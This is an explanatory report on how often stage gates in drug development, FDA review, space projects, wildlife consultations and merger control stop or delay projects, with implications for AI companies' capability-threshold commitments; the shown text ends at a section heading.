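# How often stage gates stop or delay projects, and what this implies for frontier AI thresholds

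## What a stage gate is and how to measure whether it stops anything

A stage gate is a planned decision point that a project must pass before its next stage begins. Drug companies have gates between phases of clinical testing, NASA has them between designing a spacecraft and building it, and manufacturers use them to decide which new products to keep funding. The companies that build the most capable AI models have recently adopted similar rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists among the shared elements a commitment to stop deploying or even developing a model if a dangerous ability emerges before the right safeguards are in place.

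If a company says it will hold back an AI model that crosses a danger threshold, how often do such rules stop anything? In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. AI companies have only a short record with such rules, and most of the evidence comes from older gates in medicine, engineering, weapons buying and research ethics. Counting stopped projects is a poor way to interpret that evidence.

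### The parts of a gate

Much of the vocabulary comes from product development. In *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, the management scholar Robert Cooper describes a gate as a go/kill decision point after each stage of work, staffed by the senior managers who control the money and people that the next stage needs. The consultancy Stage-Gate, which promotes the method, divides each gate into what the project team submits, the criteria for judging it, and the resulting decision. Generally, a gate consists of a test, some evidence, a gatekeeper (the person or body that decides) and the decisions the gatekeeper can make.

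The criteria at a gate depend on what the gatekeeper is worried about. A manufacturer choosing among products looks at market attractiveness, technical feasibility and financial return. NASA's *NPR 7120.5*, the agency's rulebook for managing space flight projects, has six criteria, including the adequacy of the technical approach, the cost and schedule estimates, and the plan for handling risk. Gates also differ in strictness. *The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development* distinguishes rigid gates, where failure on a single criterion can derail a project, from flexible ones, where the team may start a few later tasks before it has met every criterion. Flexibility saves time, but it leaves the gatekeeper with less work to hold back by the time of the decision.

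Stage gates vary just as much in who assesses the evidence and who makes the decision. In the commercial version, the project team summarises its own findings for a group of executives. NASA separates the two jobs further. An independent review board examines the larger projects at set points alongside the project manager, and then one named official, the Decision Authority, determines "whether and how" the project continues. A signed memorandum records the decision and the limits attached to it.

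Whether the gatekeeper has the power to refuse matters more than any of this. Cooper distinguishes gates, where managers decide whether to commit people and funds, from milestones, which check that work is on time. In many of the firms he has investigated, managers never intended to kill a project once it was under way, and their "gates" were just progress meetings.

A working gate has four main outcomes. A pass lets the project continue as planned. A conditional pass lets it continue with added safeguards or limits, which the "how" in NASA's rule allows for. A hold stops the project until it meets a stated condition. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive said he could extend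 the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. A kill ends the project.

Other lists of gate decisions differ slightly. The Stage-Gate method has a "recycle" decision, which sends the team back to redo earlier work and so amounts to a hold. Some systems also allow a waiver, which lets a project continue despite failing the gate's stated test. A simple tally would count a waiver as a pass, so anyone counting outcomes needs to record waivers separately.

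### Kill rate, delay and binding rate

The kill rate is the share of projects reaching the gate that the gatekeeper ends. The length of delay is the time between when a project is otherwise ready to move on and when the gatekeeper lets it. The binding rate is the share of projects for which the gate is binding, meaning that it makes them stop, wait or accept limits they would otherwise have avoided. The binding rate is the most informative of these measures, but it is also the hardest to obtain because it requires judging what would have happened without the gate.

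Suppose that 100 projects arrive at a gate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Projects | Projects for which the gate was binding |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 0 |
| Conditional pass | 15 | 9 |
| Hold, later pass | 10 | 10 |
| Kill | 5 | 3 |

The kill rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. For delay, suppose that six of the ten holds last 4 weeks, three last 12 weeks and one lasts 60 weeks. The holds total 120 weeks, so the mean hold is 12 weeks, while the median is 4. Averaged over all 100 projects that reached the gate, the delay is 1.2 weeks. All three figures are reasonable measures of how long the gate delays projects, so a source that gives one without saying which can mislead readers by a factor of ten.

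Kills, holds and conditional passes total 30 projects. But six of the conditional passes required safeguards that the teams had already planned, and two of the killed projects had already lost their funding. The gatekeeper's decision changed nothing for those eight. The remaining 22 projects give a binding rate of 22%, more than four times the kill rate.

### Why a low transition rate need not mean a strict gate

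Published statistics seldom include any of this. They usually show the transition rate, the share of projects in one stage that go on to the next (95% in the invented example). A low transition rate doesn't necessarily mean that the gatekeeper is strict, because projects can drop out without a gatekeeper stopping them if their results are bad, the money runs out, or the company changes its strategy.

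Clinical trials often stop early for reasons other than lack of efficacy or safety problems. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to classify the reasons sponsors gave on ClinicalTrials.gov for stopping 28,561 trials early. The most common reason was that too few patients enrolled (36.67%), while lack of efficacy and safety problems together accounted for 12.7%. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that commercial or strategic decisions were the most common reason among 312 discontinued trials in China, at 26.9%, compared with 22.4% for lack of efficacy. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 66% of 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals ended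 for non-scientific reasons.

These figures cover only trials that stopped early, so they leave out trials that finished and showed that the drug didn't work. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite other work that attributes 79% of clinical failures to efficacy or safety. The sponsors write their own explanations for stopping, and these may be incomplete. Trials that reportedly stopped for lack of patients also had weaker genetic evidence behind them, which led the researchers to suspect that some sponsors had lost faith in the drug.

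The binding rate is also hard to apply when a project fails on the evidence. A company may drop a drug the week its trial fails, without waiting for any meeting, but have run the trial only because someone at a later stage required it. In that case, the gate seems to have done nothing, even though its requirement produced the evidence that led the company to drop the drug.

Holds can reveal just as little about how strict a test is. Cooper describes a company whose 16 major projects needed 60.7 full-time-equivalent staff when it had 26. Its managers ranked the projects, funded the top six and put the other ten on hold for lack of people. Cooper also recommends "red flags", which require a project leader to report trouble at once and can lead to an emergency gate meeting. A company that does this will kill some projects between scheduled gates, and a count of scheduled gate decisions will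 miss them.

### Why a gate that never stops anything may still work

A kill rate of zero does not prove that a gate is useless. Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act creates a gate with a kill rate very close to zero. It requires federal agencies to consult expert wildlife agencies about actions that may affect a protected species. If the experts find that an action would jeopardise a species, they must suggest alternatives that would reduce or offset the harm. If no alternative exists, the action cannot lawfully proceed unless a Cabinet-level committee exempts it.

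Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, examined all 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded between 2000 and 2017. In 72 of them, the Service found jeopardy, meaning that the project would put a species' existence at risk. Every one of those projects could go ahead if its sponsors adopted the alternatives, so the kill rate was zero. In 22 consultations, however, the Service found jeopardy where the agency proposing the action had concluded that it would not harm a species. Without the gate, those actions would have gone ahead unaltered. The study treats the Service's judgement as correct and has no data on how the species fared afterwards, but it shows that a gate can change projects without ending any of them.

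Defenders of Wildlife's *New analysis dispels myths about the Endangered Species Act* (2015) reported that findings by the Fish and Wildlife Service, the other expert agency, had stopped none of more than 88,000 projects in seven years. The conservation group took this, along with median consultation times of 13 days for informal reviews and 62 days for formal ones, as evidence that the law imposes little burden. Nossaman, a law firm that represents utilities, corporations and public agencies, did not dispute the numbers. Its *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles* objects that the Service itself decides when a formal consultation begins, so much of the waiting can take place before the official count starts, and that nobody collects data on compliance costs. Both sides had an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one, and it applies to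 any gate whose operator also measures the delay. It also implies that if most of the burden is missing from the official record, so is much of the gate's effect.

Some of that effect comes before a project reaches the gate, because teams that know the test in advance redesign their projects to meet it or drop the ones that can't. Evans and colleagues found a probable example in salmon fishing, where a federal rule set numerical standards for fishery management plans that affect some protected salmon. Fisheries management and pest control were more likely than other kinds of action to end in a jeopardy finding. But for coho salmon and steelhead, fisheries management led to fewer jeopardy findings than expected by chance. The researchers estimated the chance level by randomly shuffling the findings among species and kinds of action while keeping the total for each the same. They attribute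 the lower number to the rule, which settled much of the analysis in advance.

Mergers provide better evidence of deterrence, because the government changed which deals had to pass the gate and an economist could measure the effect. American companies must notify the competition authorities before larger takeovers. In 2001 the size threshold for notification rose from $10 million to $50 million, which exempted many deals at once (American Economic Association, *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws*, 2019). Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies that did not compete, which are less likely to be challenged, showed no comparable rise, so a general merger boom is an unlikely explanation. The old gate had been deterring deals that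 never appeared in its statistics. Outright blocks had been rare even before the change, since companies usually restructure a merger that the authorities challenge.

The size of the hidden share is uncertain. The UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a review of the research, reports survey estimates that companies abandon between 4 and 18% of potential mergers because of merger control and restructure between 2 and 15%. Those ranges are wide, and they depend on people's accounts of deals that never happened. The review also notes that an authority may have few cases because it is bad at finding offences or because it has deterred nearly all of them. It offers no dependable multiplier for estimating deterred cases from visible ones.

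Suppose that in the invented example 120 projects set out for the gate and 20 never reached it, eight because their teams expected to fail and twelve for lack of money. Suppose also that 15 of the 70 projects that passed cleanly did so only because their teams had fixed a fault beforehand. The gate was then binding on 22 + 8 + 15 = 45 of the 120 projects, or 37.5%, although its kill rate is still 5%.

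But the owner of a gate that stops no projects can't assume that it is working as a deterrent. A gate deters only if teams know the test and believe the gatekeeper will enforce it. Deterrence should also leave signs, such as teams withdrawing projects shortly before the gate, redesigning them with the test in mind, or starting a rush of projects once somebody removes the gate. Without such signs, the simpler explanation for a kill rate of zero is that the gate is weak.

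### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and the set of past cases is the reference class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes joining a team in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After a year's work, the members guessed, on average, that they would finish in about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team's book took eight years. Kahneman calls a forecast based on such a record a baseline prediction. It is the forecast to make when one knows only the category a case belongs to, and the starting point for any adjustment. The argument for this method is that it puts a forecast in the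 right region, and Kahneman calls the closeness of the match in this case a fluke.

The hard part is choosing the reference class. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting, an Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman advises picking more than one, looking at the statistics for each, and thinking harder if they disagree. The endangered species reviews show how much they can disagree. Someone who knows only that a project has gone to the National Marine Fisheries Service should put the chance of a jeopardy finding at 0.3% (72 in 24,893). If the consultation has become formal, the figure is 1.5%. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which applies the same section of the same law, made two jeopardy findings in 88,290 consultations from 2008 to 2015, a rate more than a hundred times lower than the fisheries agency's. Evans and colleagues suggest that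 the rates differ because the fisheries agency protects smaller, separately listed populations, which a project can more easily endanger, and because its lighter caseload leaves more time for each review.

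## Drug trials: how many candidates each phase stops, and why

Drug development has some of the best-recorded stage gates, and most projects that enter them never reach the end. A company that wants to sell a new drug tests it in people in three phases. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) describes Phase I as a test of safety, Phase II as a test of whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase III as a test of whether it works in larger populations and against alternative treatments. The median trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to seek approval to sell the drug.

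After each of the first three phases, the company developing the drug, usually called the sponsor, reviews the results and decides whether to pay for the next step. The regulator can put a trial on hold, but its main decision comes after the sponsor files for approval. The published statistics therefore count a drug as a success in Phase I if the sponsor takes it on to Phase II, and as a failure if the sponsor drops it for any reason.

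### The transition rates

The most widely quoted rates come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug programmes. Each programme is one drug under development for one disease. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, cite Biomedtracker's figures for 9,704 programmes between 2011 and 2020. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives newer figures for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells the database.

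| Gate | Transition rate, 2011–2020 | Transition rate, 2014–2023 | Candidates arriving, out of 1,000 (2014–2023 rates) | Candidates stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% | 1,000 | 527 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% | 473 | 341 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% | 132 | 59 |
| Approval after filing | 90.6% | 91.8% | 73 | 6 |
| All four | 7.9% | 6.7% | 67 approved | 933 |

The bottom row is the likelihood of approval, the chance that a drug entering Phase I eventually reaches the market. It is the product of the four transition rates. For 2014 to 2023:

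0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Phase II is the hardest gate to pass, but Phase I stops more candidates because every candidate has to go through it. Of the 933 stopped candidates, 927 stop at gates where the sponsor makes the decision, and only 6 get as far as filing. The regulator's influence extends beyond those 6, since a sponsor that expects a refusal has little reason to file.

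The 6.7% is the product of each phase's recent success rate, so it is the chance that a drug would pass every phase if those rates stayed the same. The rates come from mostly different drugs, because a drug that entered Phase I in 2014 might not have reached Phase III until 2021. Life expectancy is calculated in a similar way, from the current death rate at each age. If the rates are changing, no real drug will have exactly a 6.7% chance.

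Chancellor lists successive estimates of a drug's likelihood of approval, which fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. The largest fall was in Phase I, where the success rate went from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies increasingly enrolling patients in Phase I, instead of only healthy volunteers, and looking for early signs that the drug works, so that they can stop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because stopping the same candidates sooner should have raised success rates in Phases II and III, but those fell too. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary by Citeline's parent company, also points to harder diseases and to crowded markets in which a drug that is neither first nor best may not earn back its cost.

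The decline may have levelled off. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes industry-wide success rates as unchanged from the year before. IQVIA runs clinical trials for drug companies and publishes annual statistics on them. The exception was a small group of emerging companies' programmes that had used AI, mostly to design the drug molecule. Their Phase I success rate over the latest three years was 75%, well above that of comparable programmes. In Phase II they did no better than the others, and too few had reached Phase III to analyse.

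Clinical development has also slowed. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, puts total clinical development time at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Part of the increase came from the intervals between trials, which grew by three months according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Any delay at a sponsor's gate would fall within these intervals. The executive attributes such gaps to late decisions, slow handoffs and poorly matched resources, none of which indicates a stricter test.

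### How the counting method changes the answer

The 6.7% comes from multiplying the shares of recorded programmes that moved on from each phase, a method Wong and colleagues call "phase-by-phase". They propose a "path-by-path" method, which follows each programme from its first trial and fills in gaps in the record. If the database shows a drug in Phase III for some disease but no Phase II trial, they assume it passed one. They then divide the number of approvals by the number of programmes that have ended. A programme counts as ended if nothing further happens within 360 days after a Phase I trial, 540 days after Phase II or 900 days after Phase III.

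For the same industry trials from 2000 to 2015, Wong and colleagues estimated a likelihood of approval of 6.9% with the phase-by-phase method and 13.8% with the path-by-path method. The Phase I success rates were 38.8% and 66.4%, respectively. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) lists errors in the original tables' Phase II and Phase III rates, which they traced to spreadsheet formatting, but none in these figures.

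An invented example shows why the two methods give different results. Suppose a database contains 100 drugs with a recorded Phase I trial, of which 40 go on to Phase II, and another 60 drugs in Phase II with no recorded Phase I trial. The phase-by-phase method gives a Phase I success rate of 40 out of 100, or 40%. The path-by-path method treats the other 60 drugs as having passed Phase I, so it gives 100 out of 160, or 62.5%.

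However, the path-by-path method restores only the missing successes, because a drug that failed an unrecorded Phase I trial has no later trial from which to infer the missing one. If failures went unrecorded as often as successes, the example would have 150 failures instead of 60, and the true success rate would be 100 out of 250, which is 40% again.

Wong and colleagues argue that their records are fairly complete, because medical journals and regulators now expect sponsors to register trials in advance. But they note that the two methods give the same result when no transitions are missing, so a twofold gap means that many are missing. The true figure for those years is probably between 6.9% and 13.8%.

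The approval rate also depends on whether a study counts drugs or programmes, because companies often test one drug against several diseases. A drug that enters trials for five diseases and wins approval for one counts as one success out of five by programme and one out of one by drug. When Wong and colleagues restricted their path-by-path calculation to each drug's lead disease, the likelihood of approval rose from 13.8% to 21.6%.

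Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the number of drugs that 18 large pharmaceutical companies had in clinical trials between 2006 and 2022 (2,092) with the number of new drugs from those companies that the FDA approved in the same period (274), without breaking the results down by phase. They report an average likelihood of first approval of 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. That average weights each company equally, so Eisai, with 38 drugs, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Dividing total approvals by total drugs gives 13.1%.

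Schuhmacher and colleagues' method is weak at both ends of the period, because some drugs approved soon after 2006 had done most of their trials earlier, and some drugs in trials in 2022 may still win approval. Their sample is also limited to 18 large, experienced companies that survived the whole period. They suggest that smaller biotech firms, which make up much of the other samples, have fewer resources and take more risks.

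| Source | Years | What it counts | Method | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Drug and disease | Phase by phase | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug and disease | Phase by phase | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug and disease | Path by path | 13.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Drug, 18 large companies | Approvals divided by drugs in trials | 14.3% |
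| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug, lead disease only | Path by path | 21.6% |

Estimates of the share of drug candidates that succeed range from about one in fifteen to more than one in five, so a figure quoted without its method could be off by a factor of three. Even at the highest estimate, nearly four out of five candidates stop. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found similar results in older records. They collected 60 published estimates of the failure rate covering 1963 to 2017, and only one was below 70%. The average was 79.5% in the 1980s, the lowest of any decade, and 90.8% in the 2010s. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or sell alternatives to it, so they have an interest in showing that drugs tested on animals often fail in people. But the estimates come from other people's studies, and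 the researchers registered their protocol before collecting the data.

### Why sponsors stop

The clearest evidence on why drugs fail comes from late-stage trials. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs that, between 1998 and 2008, entered pivotal trials, the large trials meant to support an application for approval. By 2015, 344 had failed. The researchers attributed 195 of the failures (57%) to inadequate efficacy, 59 (17%) to safety concerns and 74 (22%) to commercial reasons. The other 16 fell outside these categories.

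Safety accounts for a larger share of failures in two smaller samples. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review about testing drugs on laboratory-grown heart cells, summarises both. Among 105 failures in 2011–2012 with a stated reason, 56% were for efficacy and 28% for safety. Among 174 in 2013–2015, the figures were 52% and 24%, with another 21% for strategic or commercial reasons. In both samples, safety failures included drugs whose effective dose was too close to their harmful dose. Such a drug might be safe only at doses too low to work, so it fails on both efficacy and safety.

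Across all phases, Filipova and colleagues found that efficacy, safety and how the body absorbs and processes the drug accounted for about 77% of failures on average. Commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons accounted for about 23.5%. The shares total slightly more than 100% because a drug can fail for more than one reason.

These categories are less reliable than the percentages make them look, because sponsors often give no reason for stopping a drug. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* covers 92 heart, kidney and metabolic drugs that companies abandoned between 2011 and 2022, and 52 of them had no stated reason. Commercial failures are especially hard to check. Sponsors or investigators had published the pivotal results for 40% of the 344 late-stage failures, but for only 6 of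 the 74 that failed for commercial reasons. Disappointing trial results could easily have contributed to some of those 74 failures.

### How many stop for safety alone

A capability threshold tests whether an AI model is dangerous, not whether it works, so efficacy failures in drug trials have no counterpart. The nearest equivalent in drug development is stopping a drug because it is unsafe.

In the late-stage sample, 59 of the 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials (9.2%) failed for safety reasons, and 30% failed for lack of efficacy. Safety accounts for 17% of the failures, but a forecast for the next drug to enter pivotal trials should use the 9.2%, because it is a share of all the drugs that entered.

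Phase II drugs stop for safety more often, although the estimate is rougher because it combines two samples. At Chancellor's rates, about 85% of the drugs that enter Phase II stop before filing. If 24% of those stops are for safety, as in the 2013–2015 sample, then about 20% of drugs entering Phase II stop for safety. The 24% leaves out 44 failures for which the sponsor gave no reason. If none of those was for safety, the estimate falls to 16%.

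The share of candidates stopped for safety is even harder to determine in Phase I, although safety is that phase's main purpose. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that sponsors tend to keep their Phase I entries on the public registry to a minimum to avoid helping competitors. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials stopped early were more likely to have stopped for safety in Phase I than in later phases, with an odds ratio of 2.4. This ratio doesn't measure the share of all Phase I candidates stopped for safety.

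Far fewer trials stop midway for safety. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues put the share of trials that stop early at 7.9% and classified 3.38% of those stops as due to safety or side effects. Multiplying the two gives 0.27%, or about one trial in 375. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, the study of German and Californian university hospitals, found a similar share of terminated trials, with evidence of harm listed as the reason for 15 of 367, or 4%.

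The 0.27% and 9.2% figures differ mostly because they count different things. A sponsor that drops a drug usually does so after finishing a trial and studying the results. Wong and colleagues found that 81% of Phase II trials and 85% of Phase III trials ran to completion, although far fewer of the drugs moved on. One drug also goes through several trials, and many registered trials come from universities and other bodies outside industry, which may be studying a treatment already on the market. The 0.27% is the closer comparison for how often a finding of danger interrupts work already under way, and the 9.2% is closer to the chance that such a finding keeps a product from release after years of testing.

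Neither figure isolates safety perfectly. In *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, two researchers planned to sort trials that stopped because of their data into efficacy and safety groups, but they couldn't always tell which had been decisive because sponsors often cited both when judging whether the benefits were worth the risks. Some of the 59 drugs may therefore have had weak benefits as well, in which case fewer were stopped for safety alone. Some commercial failures may also have hidden a safety problem. Even if all 74 of them did, along with the 16 unclassified failures, safety would have stopped 149 of the 640, or 23%.

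The rate of safety stops also depends on the type of drug. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that cancer trials were about twice as likely as others to stop for safety or side effects. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* shows a similar pattern in China, where safety accounted for 11.7% of discontinued cancer trials and 5.1% of other discontinued trials.

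### Why these gates stop so much

Low transition rates partly reflect how much risk companies accept when they choose which candidates to test. A successful drug can pay for many failures, so it makes sense to start trials on candidates that will probably fail. Chancellor suggests that a falling success rate may be a good sign if it means that companies are taking on diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the record is poor. London and Kimmelman, in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, add that failures in well-designed trials produce useful evidence about theories of disease and the limits of drugs already in use.

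Being stricter before trials begin should raise a company's success rate, and may have done so for a time at AstraZeneca, but the evidence for a lasting effect is thin. Chancellor credits the company's recent run of approvals to a framework that judges every programme against strict criteria. Filipova and colleagues list a failure rate of 78.3% for 102 AstraZeneca candidates from 2012 to 2016, while every other estimate for the 2000s and 2010s was between 87% and 95%. But over the longer period that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, AstraZeneca's likelihood of approval was 13.2%, slightly below the average of the 18 companies.

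The tests are also hard to change. Regulators require any application to include each phase's tests, which Wong and colleagues describe as distinct and predefined. Sponsors set their own targets in a target product profile, which states how effective, safe and marketable the drug needs to be. A manager who wants to rescue a project can still argue about what a result means, but has less room to change the standard after seeing it.

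The evidence comes from testing the drug in the people who would use it. Forecasts, animal studies and early trials can all be encouraging but wrong. BioPharma Dive describes an FDA report on 22 drugs that had promising Phase II results and then failed in Phase III. Their sponsors had been confident enough to pay for the most expensive stage of testing, so a gate that relied on the sponsors' expectations would have let all 22 through.

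When a drug fails a trial, the commercial case for it usually fails too. A drug that doesn't work can't win approval, and without approval the company can't sell it, so stopping development costs little beyond the money already spent. This is partly because of the law. Filipova and colleagues date the modern American standard to 1962, when Congress began requiring proof of efficacy as well as safety, and explicit FDA approval, before a drug could be sold.

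A drug that injures some patients may still treat the disease well and have plenty of willing buyers. The sponsor gives up something valuable by stopping it, although the prospect that regulators will refuse approval makes the decision easier. An AI developer whose model crosses a capability threshold is in a harder position. The ability that makes the model dangerous may also make it more useful to customers, so the test result that should trigger a stop can strengthen the commercial case for continuing.

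## Drug regulators: an outside gatekeeper that mostly delays

The FDA itself can forbid a clinical trial to start or continue, which is called a clinical hold, and it can refuse to let the sponsor sell the drug once the trials are over. Either way, it tells the sponsor what is wrong, and the sponsor can fix the problem and try again. Both decisions are therefore holds rather than kills, and the project ends only if the sponsor can't meet the FDA's conditions or decides that doing so would cost too much.

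### How a clinical hold works

A sponsor that wants to test a new drug in people must first file an investigational new drug application. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 of these in 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. The sponsor can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold.

Under the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the order to hold a trial usually comes from the director of the division that reviews the drug. The grounds for holding a Phase I trial include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. In Phases II and III, the FDA can also hold a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. Because missing information is enough, the FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

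A full hold covers every trial under the application, while a partial hold covers only some of them. If a trial is already running, the sponsor can't enrol anyone new, and current patients come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must answer every point in the FDA's written explanation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide whether the answers are good enough, and the trial can't resume until it tells the sponsor that they are. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may class the application as inactive.

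### How often the FDA holds trials, and for how long

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the 30-day review period. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days. The other 61 applications, 4.3% of the total, were still on hold or had been withdrawn by their sponsors.

The 111-day figure understates how long a typical hold lasts because it leaves out holds that hadn't ended. Only 64 of the 125 holds had ended after a year, so the median for all of them is probably a little under a year.

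The FDA's own reviewing takes little of this time. In fiscal year 2024, it received 288 replies to holds and answered 91% of them within 30 days, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Most of the rest is time sponsors need to run tests or rewrite their plans, although there can be several rounds of questions. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official quoted in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), complains that some trials never come off hold even after three to five rounds.

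Most of the 2013 holds were for problems in the application, not harm the drug had already done to patients. Clinical objections contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, problems with product quality to 60 and problems with animal testing to 39, and some holds had more than one cause. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the FDA objected to gaps in the trial plan, such as poor arrangements for monitoring side effects. In the other five, the sponsor had failed to address a known safety problem.

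Holds that companies make public are more often about harm. Of 39 such holds on early-stage cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, 29 were for toxicity. The toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve, compared with 108 days for holds over manufacturing problems. Public cases include trials already under way, in which patients may have been hurt. In January 2026, for example, the FDA put two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after one patient in a trial developed a tumour (BioWorld). Public cases are also a selective sample, because only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds (CGTLive, 2024).

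The share of applications held depends on the kind of product. The FDA held 75 (7.8%) of 956 cancer products whose applications it received between 2014 and 2017. Botanical drugs, which are made from plants and similar sources, do much worse. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications received through 2020, about a quarter of which were held or withdrawn at the first decision.

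The number of holds has also grown. Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, reports that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, up from 198 in 2012. Of the 380, 121 were partial. Much of the increase is due to more trials. Between 2014 and 2021, holds across the FDA rose by 66% and trial applications by 43%, so holds per application grew by only about a sixth.

### The decision on a marketing application

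The default reverses at the end of testing, when the sponsor can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. If the FDA decides against approval, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies to fix. The sponsor can then resubmit, which starts another review cycle.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 applications filed between October 2000 and September 2012 for drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States. The FDA approved 151 of them in the first review cycle. By June 2013 it had approved another 71, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. These delays ranged from 47 days to six and a half years.

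| Gate | Projects reaching it | Stopped | Later allowed to continue | Not allowed by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trial applications, fiscal year 2013, followed for one year after a hold | 1,410 | 125 (8.9%) | 64 (4.5%) | 61 (4.3%) |
| Applications to sell new drugs, 2000–2012, followed to June 2013 | 302 | 151 (50%) | 71 (23.5%) | 80 (26.5%) |

In both rows, only about half of the stops had proved to be delays by the end of the study. The true share is higher, because some drugs had little time to win approval after a refusal. A sponsor that applied in September 2012 had nine months to receive a refusal, fix the problem and get the drug approved. The study's cut-off date may also partly explain why its final approval rate of 73.5% is well below the industry figure of roughly 90% for drugs that reach filing.

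Sacks and colleagues found that sponsors resubmitted 87 of the 151 refused applications, and the FDA approved 71 of those (82%), mostly on the second attempt. Refusal therefore usually only delayed the drugs that sponsors resubmitted. Sponsors chose not to resubmit the other 64 during the study, and these make up most of the 80 drugs that the FDA had not approved. The 64 would not necessarily have had the same success, since sponsors presumably gave up on the drugs with the worst prospects.

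Whether the FDA later approved a refused drug depended partly on the kind of deficiency. Of the drugs that never won approval, 76% had efficacy problems, compared with 39% of those approved later. Safety problems were about equally common in the two groups, at 54% and 52%. Many safety objections concerned missing studies or too few patients, which a sponsor can fix. But in 11 of the refused applications, more patients had died on the new drug than on the treatment it was tested against, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

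Refusals over quality and paperwork can also take a long time to resolve. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for poorer countries. The FDA refused 95 of them (37%) at least once, 42 at least twice and one six times. Manufacturing and chemistry accounted for 44% of the reasons for refusal, and labelling for 23%.

The FDA now approves more applications at the first attempt. For applications received in fiscal year 2024, the FDA reports a first-cycle approval rate of 76% for drugs with priority review, which it gives to promising treatments for serious conditions, and 68% for the rest. The rates in Sacks and colleagues' sample were 68% and 40%, but the newer figures are preliminary and cover a wider range of products, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*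 counts just over 600 approvals of novel products since 2015 and 157 refusal letters, which suggests that about one decision in five was a refusal. The count relies partly on trade reporting, so it may miss refusals that companies did not disclose.

### One drug from refusal to approval

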